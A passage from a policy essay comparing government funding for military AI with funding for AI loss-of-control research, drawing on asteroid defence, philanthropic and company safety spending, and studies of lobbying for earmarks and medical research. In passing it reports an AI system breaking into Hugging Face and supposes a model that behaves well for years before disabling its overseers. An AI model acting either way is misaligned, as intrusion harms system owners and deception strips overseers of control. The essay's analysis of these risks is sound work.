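The timing doesn't prove that the astronauts were the reason. NASA also cited the National Research Council's report in its 2011 request, and Kingdon would expect officials to fund a response when experts had just described a threat and a costed remedy. The towing plan ended in 2017, but the search kept most of its funding.

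### Chelyabinsk and DART

On 15 February 2013 an object 18 metres wide exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. If shocks lead governments to budget more, this one should have had that effect. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its 2014 budget request. But the 2015 request, the first that officials drew up after the explosion, was slightly lower than the 2014 one. The explosion perhaps helped to get the 2014 request through Congress, though Congress had granted the two previous requests in full as well.

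Others give Chelyabinsk more credit. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says it galvanised interest in the danger, and Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, write that NASA took responsibility for planetary defence in 2016, in the aftermath of Chelyabinsk. The Inspector General gives a more bureaucratic explanation for the office NASA created that year, saying officials justified it with a recommendation from the Inspector General's own 2014 audit. These accounts are compatible with Dreier's if Chelyabinsk changed who was responsible without immediately changing how much they could spend.

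The next large increase came from DART, and the first view explains it well. Congress put money into the mission in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks the likely reason was the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow it. DART hit its target in September 2022 and altered the asteroid's orbit, so the money did improve protection. But astronomers have to find an asteroid before anyone can deflect it, and by early 2019 they had found only about 40% of the objects that Congress cared about. An official guided only by the threat might have put the search first.

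The spacecraft for that search, an infrared telescope named NEO Surveyor, took much longer. Designs for it date from the mid-2000s, but NASA gave the money to purely scientific missions instead, and the project made progress only when planetary defence got its own budget line. A later funding shortage helped raise its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still building it.

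Meanwhile the budget for observations, which pays for ground telescope searches, was $41 million in 2025, almost the same as in 2014, although prices had risen by about a third. The Inspector General found observatories with overdue repairs and ageing cameras, and only one full-time civil servant overseeing the planetary defence office. This seems to fit the first view, which predicts that money goes to spacecraft rather than to upkeep and planning. But the threat can explain part of it too, because NEO Surveyor can detect dark asteroids that ground telescopes miss, and NASA officials expected it to reach the 90% target 15 years sooner.

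The 2025 scare over asteroid 2024 YR4 was a more recent and cleaner test. That January, astronomers put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 above 1%, which obliged NASA to notify the rest of the government. By the end of February they had ruled out any serious risk. A few months later the White House proposed to cut NASA's science budget by 47%. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* describes a hearing where House members worried about the plan's effect on asteroid tracking. The request still included $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, and Congress raised that to $300 million, according to Kiraly (2026) in *You just saved NASA's budget*.

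Being close to launch seems to have protected the telescope more than the asteroid scare did. Congress nearly doubled the request for the Roman telescope, which is for astrophysics, while the White House had wanted to cancel a mission to Apophis, a large asteroid that will pass close to Earth in 2029. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) notes that when the White House proposed similar cuts for 2027, the missions it spared included NEO Surveyor, Roman and a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, all close to launch.

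### Who gained from the asteroid money

Whether planetary defence was ever funded without a constituency depends on whether astronomers count as one. They knew they were gaining grants and telescope time, and Shoemaker led the committee that planned the search. But a few dozen astronomers could do little to reward or punish a member of Congress. For the first decade or so they were closer to Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs than to a constituency, and they obtained a few million dollars a year.

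The weapons laboratories were a more powerful potential supporter. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor 2007) describes how asteroid scientists repeatedly met researchers from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, to discuss ways of stopping an asteroid, and argues that this helped to legitimise weapons in space. Those researchers had expertise to sell and needed new work after the Cold War. Yet NASA's early money went to telescopes. The first view has trouble explaining that choice. It makes sense if officials were thinking about the danger itself, because an asteroid must be found before anything can be done about it.

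By the 2020s asteroid detection had a more ordinary constituency. The Planetary Society, a membership organisation where Dreier works, trains volunteers to lobby Congress, and its *Day of Action Deep Prep* coached them to ask for the full $209.7 million proposed for NEO Surveyor in 2024. The National Space Society's *Prominent Space Organizations Join in Support of NASA's NEO Surveyor Asteroid-Finder* reports that the Planetary Society joined another group in protest when the telescope faced a $130 million cut. Supporters of NASA science sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages over the 2026 budget. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. This public support did not get the office a second full-time official.

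So the work received modest funding with little organised support, and large sums once it also served an astronaut programme or a laboratory that needed a mission. Dreier's evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, but fear alone doesn't easily explain the timing. If research on loss of control were funded the same way, its first large budget might come from a military programme that needed drones to obey orders reliably, rather than from an office concerned with risks to humanity.

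### What fear predicts, and who shapes it

If perceived threats decide which risks governments pay to reduce, budgets should jump soon after a shock even if nobody sells a remedy, and shrink when the danger recedes even if suppliers object. Countries that face the same enemy should also spend similar shares of their income, whatever their industries. Shocks in fields without suppliers are the most informative, because where there are suppliers, the view that organised interests decide also predicts more spending after a shock.

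Shoemaker-Levy 9 and Chelyabinsk were shocks of this sort, and neither brought a prompt jump in funding. This is only moderate evidence against the view, because neither event killed anyone and officials could have been impressed without being frightened. The anthrax letters of 2001 and Covid-19 are fairer tests because both killed people.

The two views are also hard to separate because organised groups influence which threats officials notice. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more discussion of policy than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had formed a community that was ready with proposals, while fewer people were prepared to make use of a hurricane.

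Groups with something to gain can also affect how large a threat appears. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the real number was very small. In the terms of Richardson's model, the Air Force had inflated y, the rival's spending as Washington saw it. Anyone who compared US military budgets with official threat assessments would have concluded that the United States was simply responding to danger.

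Officials can also cite a feared rival to justify spending they want for other reasons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* presents NASA's funding as a way to beat China to the Moon. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reports that the committee's bill would give NASA $24.9 billion, while the White House requested $18.8 billion. The committee may well mean what it wrote about China, but the White House requested about $6 billion less while facing the same rival.

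One way to separate the effect of perceived threats from that of lobbying is to check which came first. If intelligence analysts with no stake in drone contracts raised their estimates of Chinese drones before the Pentagon's budget rose, and contractors began lobbying only afterwards, that would favour the threat explanation. If the contractors' warnings came before the official estimates, those warnings might have caused the fear.

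## The view that the gap reflects costs, readiness and private funding

Governments might spend more on military AI than on research into loss of control because drones cost more than researchers, few alignment researchers were available to hire, and AI companies and donors were already paying some of them. Similarly, even without any lobbying, a hospital spends far more on scanners than on teaching its staff to wash their hands, though clean hands may save more lives, because scanners cost more. An official who feared loss of control as much as war, and whom no contractor had lobbied, might still spend very little on preventing loss of control.

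All of this is partly true, though some of it was truer in 2017 than it is now.

### What the whole field would cost

In 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and the rest mainly on policy. This count leaves out many academics who spend part of their time on the subject. If each person cost $1 million a year, including overheads and computing, the US government could pay for everyone in the field, worldwide, for $1.1 billion a year, or about 2% of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon wants for its drone group in 2027. The $1 million figure is generous for a university and perhaps too low for an AI company. Costs therefore explain quite well why nobody proposes to spend tens of billions on alignment researchers, but not why CAISI gets only $10 million, which would pay for ten people at the same rate.

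The Pentagon's spending on drones depends on how many it buys as well as on their price. Fear of China or pressure from contractors can influence the decision that a fleet is worth tens of billions of dollars.

Research may not stay cheap either, because experiments on large AI models need the same chips that companies use to train them. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. A regulator then moves some of the customers' share into safety research, most of it early on. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. These results depend on Gan's assumption about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, so they are not evidence that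 it does. If the assumption is roughly right, though, a government that could not find more researchers could still reduce the risk by buying computing power for the ones it had.

Anthropic, however, cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

### Whether anyone could have used the money

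In 2017 the entire field spent about $9 million. Much of the work was philosophy or mathematics, because researchers had no AI systems like today's to experiment on. An official with a billion dollars for alignment research would have found almost no researchers to fund.

Researchers still disagree about the best approach. Some try to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Others design checks to contain a model in case they fail to give it the right aims. Still others want mathematical guarantees. But this disagreement is a rather weak reason to withhold money, since medical funders routinely support rival approaches to the same disease.

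The shortage of people is more serious. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to AI safety. Its head of AI safety grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". The post also shows how fast the field can grow when somebody pays for it. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

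Some of this money created new capacity. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. It also approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. But not all the growth is real. Some commitments cover several years, such as the more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research. Coefficient also encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for staff, so part of the increase may go towards paying the same people more.

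Even so, the field's capacity can grow, since it can take on about six times as much money in two years. The field's small size explains low funding in any one year much better than low funding over a decade, because a government that expected to need alignment researchers by 2026 could have funded doctorates in 2018.

How much more money the field could absorb is uncertain. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models a scenario in which donations jump from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could use only $0.92 billion well. The field could not absorb the full yearly amount until 2033. The model seems too pessimistic about the near future. It starts from total funding of $0.22 billion in 2025, less than Coefficient alone committed that year, and Coefficient's commitments for 2026 already exceed the model's estimate of what the field could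 use in 2028. A narrower definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference. The model's general point, that money can arrive much faster than organisations can hire, still seems right.

### What donors and companies spend

Coefficient's figures are the best available for philanthropy because they come from the donor and cover three years. They exclude its biosecurity grants, which grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Adding the other main funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, brings the total for 2025 to about $500 million, or 50 times CAISI's budget. The funders' plans and recent pace suggest about $1.8 billion for 2026. This estimate is rough because it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. It also includes about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose work on AI risks extends to biosecurity, cybersecurity and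 the effects of AI on young people.

Philanthropy on this scale is new and may not last. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations depends on two stock market listings. In PierreChuzeville's model, all the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. If so, a fall in AI share prices would shrink funding for AI safety, and many researchers would depend on donors whose wealth their findings could reduce.

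Company spending is harder to estimate because the leading AI companies do not seem to publish a dollar figure for safety. Anthropic came closest in September 2026, when it published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

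That share implies a rough ceiling on safety spending in dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes that week, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of it had gone to research and development, 6% would be about $600 million for the quarter. The real amount must be lower, because Anthropic also uses its computing to serve customers. If research and development took 25% of the total, safety would get about $150 million for the quarter, or $600 million a year, before salaries. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided what to count as safety.

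Counting staff gives another rough estimate. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people responsible for AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures behind the remark as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. At $1 million each, they would cost $373 million a year. The count comes without a definition of safety work, so it may include people who build filters against misuse and leave out engineers who spend a day a week on alignment.

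Publications are a poorer guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. However, according to the analysis, Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, since the company may just have begun to publicise its products more.

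The leading companies together probably spend at least several hundred million dollars a year on safety, and possibly more than a billion. In 2023 their safety teams cost perhaps $32 million. With private money on this scale, an American official in 2026 could reasonably think that CAISI's budget hardly matters. But no official in 2017 could have held back public money because of the $9 million then going to safety.

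Much of the private money also goes to countering misuse. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyber defence, to give operators of essential American services AI tools, training and technical help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI had come under more scrutiny since its system broke into Hugging Face. Yet the largest sum that followed was for protecting potential victims rather than controlling AI systems. Protecting victims first may be sensible, because hospitals and power companies face attackers now, but this spending also introduces customers to OpenAI's tools.

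### Why a company would spend too little

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is an example. The company that develops it pays the whole cost, but rival companies, their customers and the general public get most of the benefit.

Suppose that spending x million dollars on such research produces benefits worth 200√x million dollars to society. Returns diminish as spending grows, with each further dollar bringing 100/√x dollars of benefit. Society gains from more research until that benefit falls to one dollar, which happens when x is 10,000, or $10 billion. A company that captures a fifth of the benefit gets only 20/√x dollars from its next dollar, so it stops when x is 400, or $400 million, which is 4% of the spending that would be worthwhile for society.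 Different assumptions about how quickly returns diminish would change the size of the shortfall, but the company always stops too early.

A company may capture only a very small share of the benefit from reducing the risk of losing control of AI. It can't lose more than it is worth, however much a catastrophe costs everyone else, and people not yet born can't pay it for protecting them.

Some safety research is worse for the company than this calculation implies. If a new method would make a rival's AI agents reliable enough to win customers, publishing it costs the company money. The company can keep the method secret, but then the rival's systems stay as dangerous as before.

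Research that might justify a delay is the least attractive kind for a company to fund. For example, a $5 million study might have a 10% chance of finding a defect that would postpone a new model by a month and cost the company $500 million. The company's expected loss from delay would be $50 million, ten times the cost of the study. If the defect could do $10 billion of damage, the study would be worth doing for society, but the company would want it only if it expected to bear enough of that damage itself. This may be why, in Gan's model, a regulator moves computing into safety research rather than waiting for the company to do it.

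### Reputation, liability and customers

The usual reply is that companies gain more from safety than the arithmetic suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If this works, a company that invents a safety method gets some benefit even if rivals copy it, because it attracts the better recruits first.

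This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei has an interest in believing it and gives no figures. If reputation had such a strong effect, one would expect the worst performers to catch up. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades.

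Customers' demands are probably the strongest of these pressures. A firm that lets an AI agent into its accounts wants it to follow instructions and not delete anything, and will pay for that. One of the best-known alignment techniques, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, became standard largely because it made chatbots more useful. But customers reward the kinds of control they can observe. They would have trouble noticing a model that behaves well for years and then disables its overseers when it gets the chance, let alone paying extra to avoid one.

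Liability has a similar limit. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company can sue the developer, which gives the developer a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. But the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed everything the developer owns, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue.

A company can also choose to care about more than profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock market listing, Anthropic tells investors that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This lets directors spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but sets no minimum. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices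 for safety and would not slow down on its own. A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The filing may therefore be better evidence of what Anthropic thinks investors want to read than of what it will do. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a lack of money is not what holds it back.

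These pressures seem to narrow the shortfall considerably for everyday reliability, but much less for rare catastrophes or for research that could stop a release. Private funding therefore can't justify a tiny public budget for such research. It may still help explain one, because an official who reads that companies and donors spend a billion dollars on "AI safety" may not ask which kinds of work the money funds.

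### Comparing research with research

If costs, readiness and private funding explain the gap, most of it should disappear when one compares safety research with military research, excluding weapons purchases. The Pentagon's drone group got about 23 times as much as CAISI for 2026. That ratio would fall to a little over two if only a tenth of the group's money were research, but if nearly all of it were, costs would explain almost none of the difference between the two budgets.

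The Pentagon reports research and development separately from procurement, but its definition of development includes building and testing weapon prototypes. A fair comparison would use only basic and applied research, and would move any military research on keeping weapons under human control into the safety total. Civilian agencies would also have to say how much of their "AI security" money pays for research on controlling AI systems rather than cyber defence or tests for misuse.

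The comparison has to count private money on both sides, since drone makers also spend their investors' money on research. For AI companies, this would require yearly dollar figures for salaries and computing, with alignment listed separately from misuse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to measure the computing. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of computing used for each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the shares. Their rule would count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. Training on people's ratings would then probably not count as safety, and private safety spending would look smaller than the companies' own figures suggest.

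Donors would need to report what their grantees spend each year, because counting a three-year grant in the year it is announced overstates that year's funding and understates the next two. Funders would also have to publish how many good proposals they reject for lack of money to test the argument about readiness. Applications to Britain's Alignment Project, a government-backed fund for alignment research, offer some evidence of this kind. If most good proposals already have funding, a larger public budget would mainly raise salaries, at least until more people had trained.

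## Whether lobbying causes public funding

If costs and private money explain only part of the gap between drones and alignment research, organised pressure may explain some of the rest, provided that lobbying affects public funding. Some figures suggest a link. Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) reports that earmarks for universities grew by 31% a year after inflation from 1996 to 2003, when 716 institutions shared $2 billion. Universities' spending on lobbying also rose, from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003.

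The figures could look much the same if lobbying had no effect on funding. A university that wins a large grant can afford a lobbyist, so the money may cause the lobbying (reverse causation). Lobbying and funding may also have a common cause. For example, a rise in deaths from a disease gives Congress a reason to pay for research and families a reason to organise.

A simple comparison can also hide an effect of lobbying. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) found in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* that universities whose own senator or representative sits on an appropriations committee spend less on lobbying than other universities. Someone comparing the two groups would see generous earmarks alongside modest lobbying, and might conclude that lobbying hardly matters.

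Randomly assigning lobbyists to diseases or universities would settle whether lobbying causes public funding, but nobody can do that. Researchers have instead looked for situations that come close to random assignment.

### Universities and their earmarks

De Figueiredo and Silverman chose to study universities because most of the usual obstacles to measuring lobbying are smaller there. A 1995 law made organisations report their lobbying spending. An earmark has a dollar value and a named recipient, unlike a favourable clause in a regulation. Most universities cannot legally donate to campaigns, so lobbying is nearly their only means of influence. Researchers can also use department rankings to make some adjustment for quality. Requests expire each year, which makes it easier to match each year's lobbying with its results.

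To deal with reverse causation, the study used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a university's earmarks only by changing how much it lobbies. The variable was the overhead rate, the percentage that the government adds to a research grant to cover buildings and administration. If universities lobby different amounts only because their rates differ, any matching difference in their earmarks must come from the lobbying.

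A 10% increase in lobbying brought 2.8% more in earmarks for universities with a member on the House appropriations committee, and 3.5% more for those with a member on the Senate committee. A university with a House committee member that spent $100,000 on lobbying and received $1 million in earmarks could expect another $28,000 if it spent $10,000 more on lobbying. Without a committee member, the benefit was often indistinguishable from zero. Outside the Beltway's *Universities Financed Increasingly Through Subsidies* puts that benefit at $1.56 for each extra dollar, which is a poor return once the university has paid for the work the earmark is meant to fund.

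In a 2002 working paper, de Figueiredo and Silverman had estimated average returns of $11 to $17 per dollar spent on lobbying for universities with a senator on the committee and $20 to $36 for those with a House member. These figures are not directly comparable with the later percentages, because the average return can be high even when an additional dollar brings in much less. They also found that most universities represented on the committee didn't lobby. This is surprising if lobbying pays so well, though some may have considered earmarks beneath them. The top research universities were less likely to receive earmarks, which is consistent with the claim that they prefer to compete for grants.

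The weak point is the instrument, the university's overhead rate. Universities with expensive laboratories tend to have high overhead rates, and a legislator might favour a large laboratory for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Adjusting for rankings and the presence of a medical school helps, but nobody can prove that the overhead rate affects earmarks only through lobbying.

Even if the estimates are right, they describe who gets the money. One university's gain may be another's loss, with the total unchanged. Evidence on the total is more anecdotal. In the late 1970s the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists, Kenneth Schlossberg and Gerald Cassidy, to get funding for a centre on nutrition and ageing. They succeeded, then looked for other universities to represent. Academic earmarks rose from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. The lobbyists probably increased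 the total as well as influencing who received it, but Congress was handing out more earmarks of every kind in those years.

### Patients' groups and medical research

Medical research is more like AI safety research than a university building is, because scientists normally decide which projects are good enough to fund. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best asked how much patients' advocates changed those decisions. She followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, combining data on federal research spending and deaths with the tax records of disease charities and lists of advocates who testified in Congress.

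On average, every $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease was associated with $25,000 more in research money the next year. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quotes this figure and a warning that the data cannot separate cause from effect. Measuring the money a year after the lobbying rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But funding usually changes slowly, so a disease that already had a large budget and a rich charity would show the same pattern. A few very successful campaigns, such as the one for AIDS, may also account for much of the average.

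In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) made a stricter comparison, using 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. They compared each disease with itself in other years, after adjusting for changes that affected all diseases in a given year. Permanent differences between diseases, such as one having wealthier patients, therefore cannot explain the result. They also traced how lobbying might influence funding. Congress rarely orders the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to spend a set sum on a rare disease. Instead, Congress adds "soft earmarks" to the reports that accompany spending bills, urging the NIH to support research on that disease.

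In one version of their model, 10% more lobbying in one year was associated with nearly 4% more soft earmarks in the next. Soft earmarks were followed by more money through calls for proposals on particular subjects. For grants that scientists propose unprompted, the estimated effect was less than a third as large and could have been zero. Lobbying had no detectable effect on grants except through soft earmarks. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the total effect at 3% to 15% of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

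Hegde and Sampat also checked whether grants led to lobbying. A tenfold increase in a disease's grants was associated with only about 1% to 2% more lobbying the following year, and with stricter controls the association was barely distinguishable from zero. Reverse causation within a year or two therefore seems a minor problem. A common cause is harder to exclude. If a famous actor falls ill with a rare disease, donations, lobbying, congressional interest and grants may all rise, even if the lobbying has no effect on the grants.

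Another limitation is that lobbying varied mostly between diseases and changed little from year to year for any one disease. The estimates use only those year-to-year changes, so they may miss the influence a charity gains slowly by building relationships with the same committee over decades.

Lobbying that influences public funding need not make research worse. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* reports that lobbying was more likely to be associated with changes in NIH funding where the science was promising. Advances in its data include the 1999 discovery of the mutations that cause Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder. An advocate who tells a busy congressional aide about such a discovery, or about a new way to detect deception in AI models, may be correcting an oversight.

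### How advocates changed the measure of need

The deadliest diseases might get the most money whatever their advocates do. Hegde and Sampat's data partly support this, because deadlier diseases received more soft earmarks even after allowing for lobbying. But when deaths from a particular disease rose or fell, neither its soft earmarks nor its NIH grants detectably changed with them. That test is weak, because the death toll of a rare disease seldom changes much in ten years.

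Deaths explained lobbying slightly better. A doubling of deaths from a disease was associated with about 4% more lobbying the next year. Yet deaths, hospital use and scientific publications together accounted for only about 4% of the variation in lobbying, so whether a disease has a strong lobby depends mostly on other things.

Best's research suggests that lung cancer and liver disease lose out on funding because people blame the patients. Pancreatic cancer kills so quickly that few patients have time to tell their stories, as Best explains in *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (Medical Xpress, 2012). It shows how a serious problem can weaken the group that would lobby for action on it.

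More surprisingly, she also found that advocacy changed how officials judged need. After activists protested against the slow early response to AIDS, the disease eventually received more research money than any other. Advocates for other diseases then complained that they were getting fewer "dollars per death". Policymakers pressed the NIH to match its spending more closely to the number of deaths from each disease, although NIH officials preferred to set priorities by scientific criteria. Officials had also thought of research money as going to scientists for the public's benefit, but advocacy led them to think of patients with a particular disease as the recipients.

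A strong link between need and funding does not prove that organised groups lacked influence, because they may have lobbied for funding to follow need. Suppose lobbyists persuade Congress to allocate all research money by deaths. A later study that compared diseases with the same number of deaths would find that lobbying made no difference, even though lobbying had produced the rule.

Dollars per death is also not obviously the right measure. It leaves out disability, and allocating money by it would fund diseases that nobody knows how to study as readily as those close to a cure. It may have caught on because it gave advocates a simple number for comparing their share with someone else's.

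### What voters reward

Patients' groups are small and attentive, but most people who would gain from preventing a catastrophe are ordinary voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether voters reward a president for preparing for natural disasters or only for helping afterwards. They matched federal spending and disaster damage with county votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning, and relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost their crops.

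Like Hegde and Sampat, they compared each place with itself over time. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the party's vote. Government spending changed in line with these results. After adjusting for inflation, relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

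Preparedness still seems to have been good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in total. The margin of error in their main figure allows a total from about $3 to $27, and doubts about their assumptions add further uncertainty. Even at $3, neglecting preparedness would cost more than it saved. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project might be less useful.

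They then tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness spending. Voters did not reward even projects that started and finished within one president's term, and larger projects did no better than smaller ones, so neither delayed benefits nor small size seems to explain it. Voters may instead be responding to cheques more than to disasters, which fits the results best. Relief won votes when it went to individuals but not when it went to communities, for example to clear debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so nobody knows whether paying people to strengthen their own roofs would win votes.

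As with lobbying, political support could be a cause of the spending as well as a result. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them, and each extra percentage point of support in the previous election was associated with 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier results, but their estimate would still overstate relief's effect on votes if the White House aimed relief at counties where its support was already growing.

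### Whether voters dislike prevention or don't see it

Surveys provide the strongest challenge to this picture. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 whether government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief. Prevention was chosen by 69% and relief by 20%. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The researchers repeated the main questions in 2023, when Covid-19 had faded from the news, and people still clearly preferred prevention.

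They also described to people a governor seeking re-election who had either raised spending or declined to. They said that an increase had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention helped the governor about three times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

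Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They examined state referendums that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, and found 11 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all the referendums. The difference is only about one referendum, and legislatures may have waited for a disaster before holding these votes. Still, voters would probably not have approved nine of the 11 if they disliked paying for prevention.

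Both sets of results can be right. The survey told people what the governor had done, whereas voters usually hear about relief on the news and may never hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a flood defence, and voters can't reward a politician for a defence they don't know about.

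Publicity could therefore do more to get voters to support prevention than trying to change their values. There is a hint of this in the results of Project Impact, a small programme from the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. The Democrats held the White House, and between 1996 and 2000 the change in their vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

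A shock can also draw public attention to prevention, though perhaps not for long. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of the drop may come from differences in how the two surveys worded the question.

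### Where lobbying seems to do little

Lobbying gained little for universities without an ally on the relevant committee, and the broadest study of American lobbying also suggests that its effects are often weak. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side won only slightly more often than the poorer one. They explained this partly by the fact that rich groups usually face other rich groups, and partly by the fact that existing policy is hard for anyone to change.

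That second reason would help an established weapons programme and hurt a new research programme, even if both had equally good lobbyists. The first reason applies less to research on loss of control, which has hardly any organised opponents.

These methods may also miss some influence. Hegde and Sampat compared diseases within the same year, so their estimates would not detect a campaign that doubled the whole NIH budget. The disease advocates Mary Lasker and Florence Mahoney arguably ran such a campaign after 1945. Frustrated by the failure of national health insurance, they took up medical research because it seemed easier to get through Congress. The NIH budget rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, gives these advocates some of the credit, along with legislators who discovered that medical research was popular and universities that came to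 depend on the money. Researchers cannot isolate the advocates' effect by comparison, because they have no comparable country without such a campaign.

Newer data may help. In *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025) have linked two decades of NIH grants and drug company trials to the burden and scientific promise of major diseases. They say systematic evidence on how this money is allocated is still limited.

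### A danger without patients

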